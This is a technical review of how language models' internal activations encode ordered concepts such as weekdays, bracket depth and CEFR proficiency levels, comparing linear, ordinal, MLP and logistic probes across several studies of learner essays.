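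Engels and colleagues also found some evidence that the circle was continuous. "Very early on Monday" moved Monday's activation slightly towards Sunday, and "very late" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but think they mean little. Clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

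Gupta and colleagues also looked at 32,799 excerpts of web text that ended in the name of a day. To separate the day from its context, they replaced it with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The results formed seven clusters with few points between them. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle, and that the smooth ring exists only because researchers draw a curve through the averages.

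The same could be true of a curve through five proficiency centroids. But weekdays are an unusually hard case for continuity because there is no day between Monday and Tuesday, whereas a text can easily lie between A2 and B1.

### Four ordered quantities

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, asked whether the character-count result extends to other ordered quantities. Their four tasks covered how deeply brackets are nested, how far Python code is indented, the row and column of a table cell, and a number's order of magnitude. They averaged the activations in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B for each value of each quantity, then counted how many directions it took to capture 90% of the variance between the averages.

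| Quantity | Values | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0 to 10 | 1 |
| Table column | 0 to 8 | 1 |
| Table row | 0 to 14 | 1 to 4, depending on the model |
| Indentation | 0 to 5 | 2 to 3, but about 1 in some layers of Qwen3-4B |
| Order of magnitude | 0 to 8 | 4 to 5 |

Bassi and Tomar describe the results for brackets and columns as a replication of the character-count curve, but "one-dimensional" means different things in the two cases. The character-count curve is one-dimensional because a single number gives a point's position along it, even though the curve spans six dimensions. If one direction captures more than 90% of the variance, the centroids lie close to a straight line, which favors the linear and ordinal probes over the manifold view.

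It is doubtful that bracket depth lies even along a straight line. In Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 has its own direction, while the averages for depths 2 to 10 all point in nearly the same direction as each other. Much of the variation along the line may therefore reflect whether there are any brackets, rather than how deeply they are nested. The bracket probe was also at least 99% accurate on its training tokens but only 53–57% on new ones.

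The result for order of magnitude is the most surprising, because numbers have the most obvious scale. A linear probe could predict magnitude on new tokens to some extent, with a best R² of 0.54 to 0.69 depending on the model, but the centroids showed no clear order. Bassi and Tomar suggest that a quantity is encoded cleanly when it follows directly from the token, as with a bracket, and less cleanly when the model has to combine several positions or work out a meaning. Their evidence is limited to four tasks. If they are right, proficiency would have a messier encoding, because it depends on meaning and on the whole text.

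They also warn that all of this describes only centroids. The tokens behind each average could be widely scattered, or form several separate groups, without moving the centroid. Similarly, if Italian and Portuguese B1 essays form two distant groups, the B1 centroid lies between them, where there may be no essays.

In a further experiment, Bassi and Tomar replaced a token's position along the top three directions with that of a token with a different value. For indentation in Gemma-2-2B, this cut the probe's accuracy from 93% to 43%, while doing the same along three random directions had almost no effect. This suggests that the information is concentrated in the top three directions, but it doesn't show that the tokens lie along a curve within them.

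### What an MLP regressor can fit

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan included an MLP regressor among their probes to allow for a curved encoding. It has one hidden layer:

$$\hat{y} = w_2 \cdot g(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2, \qquad g(x) = \max(0, x)$$

Each row of W₁ holds the weights of one hidden unit, which computes a weighted sum of the activation's components and outputs zero if the sum is negative. The unit's output is therefore flat on one side of a boundary and rises at a constant rate on the other. The probe adds the outputs of many units, so its prediction can change slope at each boundary, while a linear probe has the same slope everywhere.

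In the earlier example of five centroids spaced around three quarters of a circle, with B1 at (1, 0), the best linear probe puts A1 above A2 and C+ below B2.

| Level | Position (u, v) | Linear probe | Rounded | MLP regressor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (−0.71, −0.71) | 1.78 | A2 | 1 |
| A2 | (0.38, −0.92) | 1.40 | A1 | 2 |
| B1 | (1, 0) | 3.00 | B1 | 3 |
| B2 | (0.38, 0.92) | 4.60 | C+ | 4 |
| C+ | (−0.71, 0.71) | 4.22 | B2 | 5 |

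With equal numbers of essays at each centroid, the linear probe gets only B1 right but still reaches a QWK of 0.80. The MLP regressor in the last column is

$$\hat{y} = 3 + 1.08v + 1.41\max(0,\,v-u-0.54) - 1.41\max(0,\,-v-u-0.54)$$

The MLP needs only four hidden units. Two compute the term 1.08v, and the other two each activate at one end of the arc, where the linear prediction turns back.

However, this formula does not describe the arc. An essay at (−1, 0) lies in the gap between A1 and C+, directly opposite B1. The last two terms cancel there, so the probe predicts exactly 3, the same grade it gives an essay at the B1 centroid. Its output does not indicate that the first essay is unusual.

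An MLP regressor is "manifold-aware" only in the loose sense that it can assign the right score to each point on a curved encoding. With enough hidden units it can approximate any continuous function of the activation, so it could equally well fit a straight line or five clusters in a random order. It doesn't have to use few dimensions or give neighbouring essays similar scores.

The only restraint is a penalty on large weights. According to scikit-learn's *Neural network models (supervised)*, the guide to the software that Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan used, training minimises

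$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{2n}\lVert W \rVert^2$$

Multiplying the loss by 2n shows that α has much the same effect as λ in ridge regression. The linear probe used λ = 1, whereas scikit-learn's *MLPRegressor* defaults to α = 0.0001, so the penalty on the MLP is far weaker.

The size of the hidden layer is slightly unclear. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan say it equals the length of the activation, and their parameter counts match this. But they also say they kept the software's default settings except for a longer training limit, and the default hidden layer has 100 units. With 100 units, the probe on the largest Qwen3 model would have about 410,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million.

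An MLP can also end up with different weights from different random starting points, which ridge regression does not, and it is sensitive to the scale of its inputs. An MLP can therefore score poorly because of how it was trained, even if the activations encode proficiency along a perfect curve.

### Fitting the curve itself

The stricter alternative is to build the curve first and then read positions from it. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a simple version for letters, ages, weekdays and months, used mainly to move activations along the curve. The method reduces the activations to 64 dimensions, averages them for each value, and joins the averages in order with a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces. For weekdays and months, it closes the curve into a loop.

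To grade a new essay, a researcher would find the nearest point on the curve:

$$\hat{t} = \arg\min_{t}\, \lVert B^{\top}h - \gamma(t) \rVert$$

where B holds the directions kept and γ(t) is the point at position t. Unlike the MLP regressor, this also gives the distance that remains between the essay and the curve. For the essay at (−1, 0), the nearest points are the two ends of the arc, both 0.77 away on a circle of radius 1. That is a clear warning that the curve doesn't describe this essay.

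With only five levels, a successful fit is very weak evidence for a curved manifold. The spline passes exactly through every centroid, wherever they are. Five points also always fit into four dimensions, so a low-dimensional result is guaranteed. The centroids for 150 character counts, by contrast, could have spanned 149 dimensions, but six were mostly enough. Useful evidence would have to come from essays between levels, which some of the corpora might supply. In ZAEBUC and CEFR-ASAG, the label is the rounded average of three raters' scores, so the unrounded averages would show which essays fell between two grades. In ICLE500, the levels come from a ranking of the essays, which is finer still.

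Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, proposes a method that doesn't force the curve through the averages. His Manifold Probe looks for a function f of the concept's value z that a linear map can predict well from the activations, by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(z_i) - w\cdot h_i - b\bigr)^2 + \lambda_w\lVert w\rVert^2 + \lambda_f\int f''(z)^2\,dz$$

The last term penalises functions that bend sharply. To rule out the trivial answer f = 0, f must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If f(z) were simply z, rescaled, this would be the ridge probe again. After finding the best f, the method looks for further functions uncorrelated with the earlier ones. It then fits a direction u for each and adds them up:

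$$\hat\phi(z) = f_1(z)\,u_1 + \dots + f_d(z)\,u_d$$

Modell applied it to the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books in Llama 2 7B. The activations encoded several functions of the date, some of them more precisely than the date itself, and together these roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. This fits the earlier argument that a curve makes more functions readable. (*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) takes another approach and compares named shapes directly.)

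The Manifold Probe assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the text. This is false in learner corpora, where, for example, almost all the Italian essays are at A2 or B1. The method would still produce a smooth curve from such data, but the curve might partly reflect differences between languages or exam tasks. With five levels, it could also find at most four functions, so the smoothness penalty could do little to distinguish a real curve from one that arose by chance.

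### How far proficiency resembles a character count

Most of the evidence for curves concerns quantities with exact values that a program could compute or look up, such as a character count, a year or the depth of a bracket. Many of these quantities also directly affect the next token. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that their results may be so clear because the model is very good at predicting line breaks. They add that describing the geometry directly is straightforward for known continuous variables but difficult for concepts that are hard to quantify.

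Proficiency is a difficult property to probe for, because it is "continuous, graded, and fuzzy", as Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan put it. It varies by degrees, like age and temperature, and estimating how advanced a writer is would help a model predict the next word of a learner's essay. There is therefore some reason to expect models to encode proficiency, but much less reason to expect them to encode it cleanly.

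Mean-pooling adds a complication that the character-count study doesn't have. The average of points on a straight line stays on the line, but the average of points on a curve is usually not on the curve. For example, if half of an essay's tokens are at each end of a half circle, their average is at the circle's centre. So even if a model encodes the difficulty of each word along a curve, mean-pooled essays could fill the space inside it.

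Centroids can also follow a bent path when the model has no curved encoding. Suppose again that linking words and accuracy have separate directions, at right angles to each other. Learners might improve mostly in linking words up to B1 and mostly in accuracy after that, which would put the five centroids at (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 2). A spline through these points bends at B1 and looks like a curved manifold. But the two coordinates sum to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a linear probe recovers the level exactly, and the bend reflects the order in which learners acquire the two skills.

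## The case for separate clusters: logistic and MLP classifiers

CEFR levels are also categories that institutions maintain. Schools run B1 courses and exam boards set B1 tasks, so texts at one level tend to share topics, constructions and text types that are rarer at the next. Some boundaries are purely administrative, and a single test point can move a writer up a level. *Classifying German Language Proficiency Levels Using Large Language Models* (Ahlers, Brunsmann and Schilling, 2025) describes how Falko, a corpus of texts by advanced learners of German, converts the writer's score on a separate test into a level: 60 to 79 is B2, 80 to 89 is C1, and 90 or more is C2. A language model that has processed a lot of teaching material might therefore store "B1 text" as a separate category rather than as a point on a scale that continues to B2.

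Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan included a logistic probe to allow for "non-connected clusters". They also preceded every essay with an instruction to assess its CEFR level, which might encourage a model to encode the name of a level instead of a position on a scale.

### One weight vector per level

The logistic probe has a separate weight vector w<sub>k</sub> and offset b<sub>k</sub> for each level k. An essay's score for that level is w<sub>k</sub>·h + b<sub>k</sub>, and the softmax function turns the five scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

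$$P(y = k \mid h) = \frac{e^{\,w_k \cdot h + b_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{\,w_j \cdot h + b_j}}$$

On the largest Qwen3 model, this probe has 20,485 parameters, five times as many as the linear probe.

Training minimises the sum of −ln P(y<sub>i</sub> | h<sub>i</sub>) over the essays, plus a penalty on large weights. The loss for each essay depends only on the probability the probe gives to the true level. If the probe gives an A1 essay a 40% probability of being A1, the loss is 0.92 whether the other 60% is on A2 or on C+. Shuffling the names of the levels would therefore not change this probe's accuracy, but it would make the linear and ordinal probes much less accurate if the levels lay along a line.

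Choosing the most probable level, the usual final step, also ignores the order of the levels. Suppose the probe gives an essay a 40% probability of A1, 25% of B1 and 35% of B2. It predicts A1, with an expected squared error of 4.15. Predicting B1 would be right less often but would reduce the expected squared error to 1.95. This step can therefore lower a classifier's QWK even if its probabilities are exactly right.

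### What the logistic probe assumes

The probe assigns an essay to level k if, for every other level j,

$$(w_k - w_j) \cdot h + b_k - b_j \ge 0$$

Each inequality keeps the points on one side of a flat boundary. If two essays satisfy it, so does every point on the straight line between them. Each level's region is therefore convex, which means it has no dents, holes or detached parts. If the A2 essays lay directly between the Italian B1 essays and the Portuguese B1 essays, no logistic probe could classify all three groups correctly.

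A logistic probe does not require gaps between levels, though. Its five regions fill the whole activation space, and a boundary can run through a gap between two clusters or through the middle of a dense group of essays. The probe can therefore divide a continuum into five bands as easily as it can separate five clusters.

It can even reproduce the ordinal probe. Suppose every weight vector is a multiple of the same vector, so w<sub>k</sub> = s<sub>k</sub>w. If t = w·h is the essay's position along that direction, the score for level k is s<sub>k</sub>t + b<sub>k</sub>, which is a straight line when plotted against t. As t increases, lines with steeper slopes overtake the others, so the levels follow one another in the order of their s<sub>k</sub>. If s<sub>k</sub> = k, the boundary between level k and the next one is at

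$$\theta_k = b_k - b_{k+1}$$

Offsets of 0, −0.5, −2, −5 and −9.5 put the boundaries at 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 4.5, the same as the ordinal probe's thresholds in the earlier example of an uneven scale. An essay at 1.6 scores 2.8 for B1 and 2.7 for A2, so the classifier labels it B1, as the ordinal probe did.

The logistic probe can therefore fit separate clusters but doesn't require them. In this special case, it differs from the ordinal probe only in that it has to learn the order of the levels from the data, while the ordinal probe is given the order in advance.

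### Counting the directions in the weights

A researcher can check how close a fitted probe comes to the one-dimensional case. Adding the same vector to all five w<sub>k</sub> leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the first step is to subtract their mean. The five centred vectors become the rows of a matrix W. Since they add up to zero, W has a rank of at most 4, meaning that the rows span at most four independent directions. A singular value decomposition splits W into those directions:

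$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{4} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each v<sub>i</sub> is a direction in activation space, u<sub>i</sub> gives the five levels' positions along it, and σ<sub>i</sub> measures how much it contributes. If σ<sub>1</sub> is far larger than the rest, the probe is close to one-dimensional, and u<sub>1</sub> shows whether the levels are in the right order.

Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *MAxBench*, apply this decomposition to classifiers for concepts such as animals and countries. For one type of classifier they also use the effective rank, which counts directions according to their size:

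$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Four equal values of σ give an effective rank of 4, while values of 10, 1, 1 and 1 give 2.2. This classifier is trained with a penalty that favours low rank, which would be useful for studying proficiency. If the penalty reduced the weights to one direction without worsening predictions on new essays, there would be little reason to believe in separate clusters.

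A high rank is harder to interpret. With more than four weights per training essay, noise alone adds directions. The logistic weights for the two larger Qwen3 models may also be unreliable, because the fits often failed to converge even after Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan raised the limit from 100 iterations to 1,000. A curve can also produce a high rank. An arc needs two directions, and the weight vectors of the 150 logistic probes that Gurnee and colleagues fitted to a continuous character count lie mostly in a six-dimensional subspace.

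Detectors for individual proficiency levels would not prove that the levels form separate clusters either, because a series of detectors can cover a continuous scale if neighbouring ones overlap. Bassi and Tomar used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large dictionary of features, to look for features that track bracket depth. At one layer of Gemma-2-2B, 15 of the top 20 features were selective, with a peak at some depth more than three times their average.

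For concepts with many categories, a single direction does seem to be too few. Appapogu and colleagues sampled points from each subspace they had fitted, moved a model's activations towards those points, and had another language model judge how fluently and broadly the output covered the concept. On Gemma-3-1B, the subspace from a linear classifier scored 1.54 out of 2 and a single direction scored 1.04. However, sampling in all directions around the concept's average activation already scored 1.39, so much of the gain came from starting in the right place. (This baseline did much worse on the three larger models.)

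Four of the six concepts have no natural order, so the result is weak evidence about a graded concept like proficiency. The comparison was inconclusive for days of the week, which do have an order. A curve through the averages scored higher than the classifier's subspace on Gemma-3-27B (1.93 to 1.79) but lower on Llama 3.1 8B (1.71 to 1.80).

### Categories as corners

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) represents each category as a vector, and a concept such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish} as the polytope with those vectors as its corners. It also proves that, under a certain condition, k categories form a simplex, a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron whose k corners span k − 1 dimensions. If proficiency levels meet that condition, five of them would span four dimensions.

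The condition is roughly that every possible mix of probabilities over the categories is produced by some context. This is plausible for animals, since a sentence could easily be about either a mammal or a fish but not a bird. It is doubtful for proficiency, because it would require a context where A1 and C+ are both likely and B1 is not, and no such context can exist if the levels lie along a line. In the worked example above, whenever A1 and C+ are equally likely, B1 is about 16 times as likely as either of them.

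Park and colleagues tested their theory on Gemma with 957 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and found the predicted shapes. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* with categories of random, unrelated objects, which also formed simplices. Animal categories formed polytopes even when the researchers replaced the model's word vectors with random, untrained ones.

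Golechha and colleagues explain that this is to be expected in a space with 2,048 dimensions, where a random point almost never falls inside the polytope formed by a few others. For much the same reason, noise alone will almost always make five proficiency centroids form a simplex, so it is more useful to measure how flat the simplex is. If it is long and very thin, with the levels in order along its length, the levels effectively lie along a line.

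A simplex also weakens the evidence from a linear probe. Because the corners are independent of each other, some linear function always equals 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 at the five corners, whichever corner belongs to which level. If the clusters were tight enough, a linear probe could predict the level perfectly even if the five clusters had no order.

There is some reason to expect a neural network to form clusters. *Neural collapse* is the tendency of classification networks to pull each category's final-layer activations towards a separate corner of a simplex. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes how researchers have found similar structure in language models by treating next-word prediction as a kind of classification. But this depends on the training objective. Developers train embedding models mainly to place texts with similar meanings close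 together, and sorting essays by level is at most a small part of that.

### The MLP classifier

The MLP classifier adds a hidden layer before the softmax:

$$P(y = k \mid h) = \operatorname{softmax}_k\bigl(W_2\, g(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\bigr)$$

The MLP classifier is the MLP regressor with the same function g but five outputs instead of one. The softmax now acts on the hidden units, so a level's region in activation space can be curved or split into several pieces.

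An MLP probe with two hidden units can solve the problem that the logistic probe could not. Suppose t is an essay's position along some direction, with the Italian B1 essays at −1, the A2 essays at 0, and the Portuguese B1 essays at 1. The hidden units max(0, t) and max(0, −t) add up to |t|. If the B1 score is |t| and the A2 score is always 0.5, the probe classifies the essays at −1 and 1 as B1 and those at 0 as A2.

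An MLP classifier can learn separate rules for the same proficiency level, which helps if a model encodes B1 differently in each language. This also makes memorisation easier, because the classifier can learn one rule for the Italian exam texts and an unrelated rule for the Portuguese ones. An accurate MLP classifier may therefore have found nothing that B1 texts in different languages have in common.

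### Errors between neighbouring levels

The training loss for both classifiers does not depend on the order of the levels. If their errors follow that order anyway, the pattern must come from the activations or the labels.

Ahlers and colleagues trained an MLP classifier, with three hidden layers instead of one, on German texts at all six levels. Its input was the last token's activation at the last layer of LLaMA-3-8B. The classifier was exactly right for 65.8% of texts and within one level for 99.2%. Their confusion matrix covers 120 texts, 20 per level, and shows 41 errors. Forty are between neighbouring levels, and the other is a B2 text placed at C2. If the errors had been spread evenly over the wrong levels, only about 14 would have been between neighbours. The matrix gives a QWK of 0.94, though the even spread of texts over six levels helps raise it.

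This is good evidence that the errors follow the order of the levels. It does not show that the levels form a continuum, because separate clusters arranged in order would produce the same pattern. A text on the edge of the B1 cluster is most likely to be misclassified as A2 or B2, whether or not there is a gap between the clusters. Labelling errors could also produce the pattern. Suppose the model separated the six levels perfectly, in any arrangement, but raters had put a third of the texts one level too high or too low. Nearly all the apparent errors would still be between neighbouring levels.

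The sources of the texts are a bigger problem.

| Source | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 122 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MERLIN | 57 | 306 | 331 | 293 | 42 | 4 |
| Falko | 0 | 0 | 0 | 83 | 137 | 192 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 122 of the 179 A1 texts, and 192 of the 196 C2 texts came from Falko, including 58 by native speakers. A classifier could do quite well by recognising only the source. If it answered A1 for every synthetic text, B1 for MERLIN and C1 for Falko, it would be exactly right for about 41% of texts and within one level for about 90%, assuming the test texts at each level had the same mix of sources as the full dataset.

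The classifier learned something beyond the source of the texts. All the A2 and B1 texts came from MERLIN, but it assigned A2 to 15 of the 20 A2 texts and only 6 of the 20 B1 texts. Differences between exam tasks may also have helped it separate the two levels.

Ahlers and colleagues did not fit a linear or ordinal probe, so we can't tell from their study whether the levels need separate regions. They also fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a version of the same model trained to follow instructions, and it got 76.7% of a separate set of test texts exactly right. They conclude that the model without fine-tuning does not contain enough information to do better. That seems too strong, because they probed only one layer and the unmodified model was not trained to gather a summary of the text at its last token.

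### Bloom's taxonomy

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing*, Raimondi and Gabbrielli (2026) studied Bloom's taxonomy, another ordered scale that educators have divided into levels. It sorts learning tasks by the kind of thinking they require: Remember, Understand, Apply, Analyze, Evaluate and Create. They used 1,128 questions, 188 per level, and fitted logistic probes to the final token's activation at every layer of four models.

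The probes reached about 90% accuracy by layer 2 in Qwen3-4B and layer 11 in Gemma-3-4B. Part of this accuracy came from wording, since questions at each level tend to use certain verbs, such as "define" for Remember and "design" for Create. A classifier using only weighted word counts reached 73%, and one using sentence embeddings reached 62%.

Most of the probes' errors were between neighbouring levels, whereas the two text-only classifiers' errors were more scattered. Raimondi and Gabbrielli take this as a sign that the models encode the levels as a "continuous and geometrically structured manifold" rather than as arbitrary classes. The errors suggest order, but as with the German texts, they don't establish continuity, because an accuracy of 90% is equally consistent with six fairly distinct clusters in a row.

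The distances between neighbouring centroids do not establish whether the levels form separate clusters. These distances grew from layer to layer, but activations usually become longer in deeper layers, which tends to increase the distance between any two averages. Comparing the distances with the spread of questions within each level would be a better test. Raimondi and Gabbrielli also do not establish whether distant levels, such as Remember and Create, are further apart than neighbouring ones.

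One type of error did not follow the order of the levels. In all four models, the probes repeatedly confused Apply with Create, which are three levels apart. If the levels lay along a single line, a probe would label a question halfway between these two as Analyze or Evaluate. The confusion suggests that the encoding has at least one more dimension. Raimondi and Gabbrielli suspect that it arises because questions at both levels are often phrased as direct instructions. A proficiency probe could similarly confuse two distant levels if learners at both had written the same type of text.

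## Five probes compared on learner essays in seven languages

Ahlers and colleagues fitted only one kind of probe to their German texts. In April 2026, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan compared all five on 6,049 essays by learners of Arabic, Czech, English, Estonian, German, Italian and Portuguese.

### The essays

The essays come from *UniversalCEFR* (Imperial, Barayan and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 505,807 texts with CEFR levels from 26 corpora in 13 languages. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan kept nine corpora that are openly available and contain learners' own writing, counting each language of MERLIN as a separate corpus.

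| Corpus | Language | Essays | Mean level (A1 = 1, C+ = 5) | Source of the levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLE | Estonian | 1,352 | 3.4 | Not stated |
| MERLIN | German | 1,033 | 3.0 | Standardised exams |
| COPLE2 | Portuguese | 942 | 2.7 | School tests and accreditation exams |
| MERLIN | Italian | 806 | 2.5 | Standardised exams |
| ICLE500 | English | 488 | 4.1 | Raters |
| PEAPL2 | Portuguese | 481 | 2.8 | The learner's course |
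| MERLIN | Czech | 439 | 2.8 | Standardised exams |
| CEFR-ASAG | English | 299 | 3.2 | Three examiners |
| ZAEBUC | Arabic | 209 | 3.5 | Three raters |

These levels don't all measure the same thing. In PEAPL2, a weak essay from a student on a B2 course still counts as B2. UniversalCEFR's data directory has no rater agreement figures for six of the nine corpora.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan also seem to have misdescribed two of the English corpora. They present ICLE500 as essays by French speakers on a single prompt, with levels derived from a ranking by crowd-sourced judges. UniversalCEFR's directory lists 26 first languages for the corpus. According to UCLouvain's *Announcing the ICLE500 Dataset* (2024), the essays come from the International Corpus of Learner English, and assessors assigned their levels using the Council of Europe's written assessment grid. The levels therefore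 were not derived from a finer ranking.

The other case is CEFR-ASAG. ALTISSIA (2017), the company that released the corpus, describes short answers to questions that targeted each learner's placement level. A probe could therefore predict the level fairly well from the topic of the answer. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan believed that every learner had answered the same prompt.

COPLE2 may have a more serious problem. The study's version has identical essay counts within each pair of levels: 236 each at A1 and A2, 163 each at B1 and B2, and 72 each at C1 and C2. In *The COPLE2 Corpus*, Mendes, Antunes and colleagues reported 72 written texts at A1, 382 at A2, 305 at B1, 181 at B2, 26 at C1 and none at C2. Imperial and colleagues' totals for Portuguese contain the same equal pairs, so any mistake predates the probing study.

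One possible source is an older Lisbon collection of 470 texts, which CLUL, the University of Lisbon's linguistics centre, labelled only by band (A1–A2, B1–B2 or C1–C2). Entering each text twice, once under each level in its band, would produce 940 entries, with equal numbers at the two levels of each band. The dataset has 942. This is only a guess, but if it is right, no probe could label both copies of a text below C1 correctly, which would guarantee about 400 errors over the full set of essays. It would also help explain why Imperial and colleagues' best model did worst on Portuguese, with a weighted F1 of 29 out of 100 against an average of 63 across languages.

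### Models, probes and baseline

The seven models are embedding models, which turn a text into one vector so that software can compare texts by meaning. Three are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, which share an architecture and training data and so allow a fair comparison of sizes. The other four are Google's EmbeddingGemma (0.3 billion), E5-Large (0.6 billion), E5-Mistral (7 billion) and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron (8 billion). Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan used the final token's activation for the Qwen3 models and E5-Mistral, which have causal attention, and mean pooling for the other three.

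The instruction to assess the CEFR level came before each essay, so it could affect the activation of every token in the essay, even in a causal model. The results might differ without it.

For each combination of model, layer and probe, the researchers trained on 80% of the essays (about 4,840) and tested on the other 1,210. They kept the mix of levels the same in both parts, but they don't mention keeping each learner's texts in the same part. If they didn't, a probe may have been able to recognise some writers, since Mendes and colleagues collected their 966 written texts from only 424 students.

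The probes ran on the software's default settings, except that the logistic probe and both MLPs had a longer training limit. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan do not report tuning any of the penalties, and a different penalty could change how the probes rank.

They also trained a baseline without the activations, using only the essay's total length, average sentence length and average word length. It uses XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, here 300 with a depth of four.

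Those features are sensible, since Imperial and colleagues found that measures of length had the strongest correlations with level across languages. But a baseline with only three features is easy to beat. In their experiments, a classifier with 100 linguistic features reached an average weighted F1 of 58.3, not far below the 62.8 of their best fine-tuned language model. The baseline also has no direct information about the essay's language, although a sentence of a given length may indicate different levels in German and Estonian.

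### Scores on held-out essays

The largest Qwen3 model gave these results on the in-distribution test, with each probe at its best layer.

| Predictor | Output | Parameters | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One number | 300 trees | 0.446 |
| Linear probe | One number | 4,097 | 0.677 |
| Ordinal probe | One position, four thresholds | About 4,100 | 0.692 |
| MLP regressor | One number | 16.8 million | 0.726 |
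| Logistic probe | Five probabilities | 20,485 | 0.728 |
| MLP classifier | Five probabilities | 16.8 million | 0.740 |

Every probe beat the baseline by at least 0.23. The average over all models, probes and layers was 0.587, still 0.141 above the baseline, so the advantage doesn't depend on picking the best case.

The probes could not get these scores by recognising the corpus alone. Given the level counts in this dataset, a predictor that knew only an essay's corpus and always chose the level nearest that corpus's mean would have a QWK of about 0.23. The probes must also be picking up differences between essays within a corpus, though these could be differences in topic or task as well as proficiency. Their much lower scores on corpora left out of training suggest that much of what they learned was specific to the training corpora.

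The best QWK, 0.740, still leaves many errors. If a probe's predictions have the same mix of levels as the labels, shuffling them gives a mean squared error of 2.41. Under that assumption, a QWK of 0.740 corresponds to a mean squared error of 0.63, compared with 0.78 for the linear probe and 1.34 for the baseline. A probe would have an error of 0.63 if it placed 63% of the essays one level off and the rest correctly. The misplaced share would be smaller if some essays were off by more than one level.

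The MLP classifier had the highest QWK for six of the seven models, and the linear probe had the highest for EmbeddingGemma. EmbeddingGemma has the shortest vectors, so its linear probe has only 769 parameters to learn from the same number of essays, which may make the probe less prone to overfitting.

### Comparing the probes in pairs

Comparing each pair of probes can roughly test one assumption about the encoding. In the Qwen3-8B results, a difference of 0.01 in QWK corresponds to about 29 one-level errors among the 1,210 test essays, under the same assumption about the mix of levels.

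Comparing the linear and ordinal probes tests whether the levels are equally spaced. The ordinal probe led by 0.015, or about 44 one-level errors. This is weak evidence of uneven spacing, partly because the two probes also minimise different losses. The small gap isn't good evidence of even spacing either, since making one step twice as wide changed few grades in the earlier example.

The linear probe and the MLP regressor are the best pair for testing curvature. Both predict one number and minimise squared error, but the MLP has a hidden layer and a much weaker penalty. The MLP led by 0.049, or about 143 one-level errors.

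Comparing the MLP regressor with the MLP classifier tests whether one continuous scale is enough. The classifier's QWK was only 0.014 higher, equivalent to about 41 one-level errors, so giving each level its own output adds little once the probe has a hidden layer. The classifier's lead is still slightly surprising, because QWK penalises squared errors, which only the regressor is trained to minimise.

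The logistic probe has no hidden layer, but it scored 0.051 above the linear probe and level with the MLP regressor. Adding a hidden layer to it, which gives the MLP classifier, raised the score by only another 0.012. So a hidden layer helps a lot when the probe has to predict one number, but hardly at all when it can use five separate weight vectors.

These scores make some encodings less likely. If the levels were in scattered groups, with B1 essays on both sides of the A2 essays, the logistic probe should be well behind the MLP classifier, but it wasn't. If the boundaries between levels were parallel, the ordinal probe should do about as well as the logistic probe, but it was 0.036 behind. A gentle arc would fit both results, because flat boundaries can separate the levels along an arc without being parallel. Several separate directions for different skills would also fit. Differences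 in penalties, losses and numbers of parameters could also have produced the gaps, so the scores alone are only weak evidence for the arc.

For comparison, *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested how easily probes could identify a text's language. The average gap between MLP and linear probes was at most half a point for five of the six models. The closest equivalent for the learner essays is the gap of 0.012 between the logistic probe and the MLP classifier, or 1.2 points on a 100-point scale. The metrics may differ, but neither gap suggests that linear boundaries lose much.

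Some of these differences could easily be chance. A correlation of 0.74 on 1,210 essays has a standard error of about 0.013, and QWK behaves much like a correlation when predictions and labels have similar distributions. Two probes tested on the same essays will share many errors, so the difference between their scores has a smaller standard error than either score. Even so, I would not read much into gaps of 0.012 to 0.015, while a gap of 0.049 is probably real. The classifier's lead on six models is further evidence, but the six results are not independent because they all come from the same essays.

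The probes could also rank differently on F1. When an essay could be either A1 or B1, a regressor tends to predict A2, which lowers F1 more than QWK. The MLP regressor and logistic probe differ by 0.002 on QWK, so their F1 scores could easily be further apart.

### The trend across layers

In the larger models, probes did best in the middle layers. On Qwen3-4B, for example, QWK peaked there at about 0.73. A decline in the last layers makes sense for an embedding model, because its final output should place an A2 essay and a C1 essay about the same holiday near each other.

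The best score generally improved with model size, but Qwen3-4B had a higher average over all layers than Qwen3-8B. This was because the linear probe did unusually badly on the 8B model. Without that probe, the 8B model's average was 0.002 higher. The difference between the two models was statistically significant only at layer 35.

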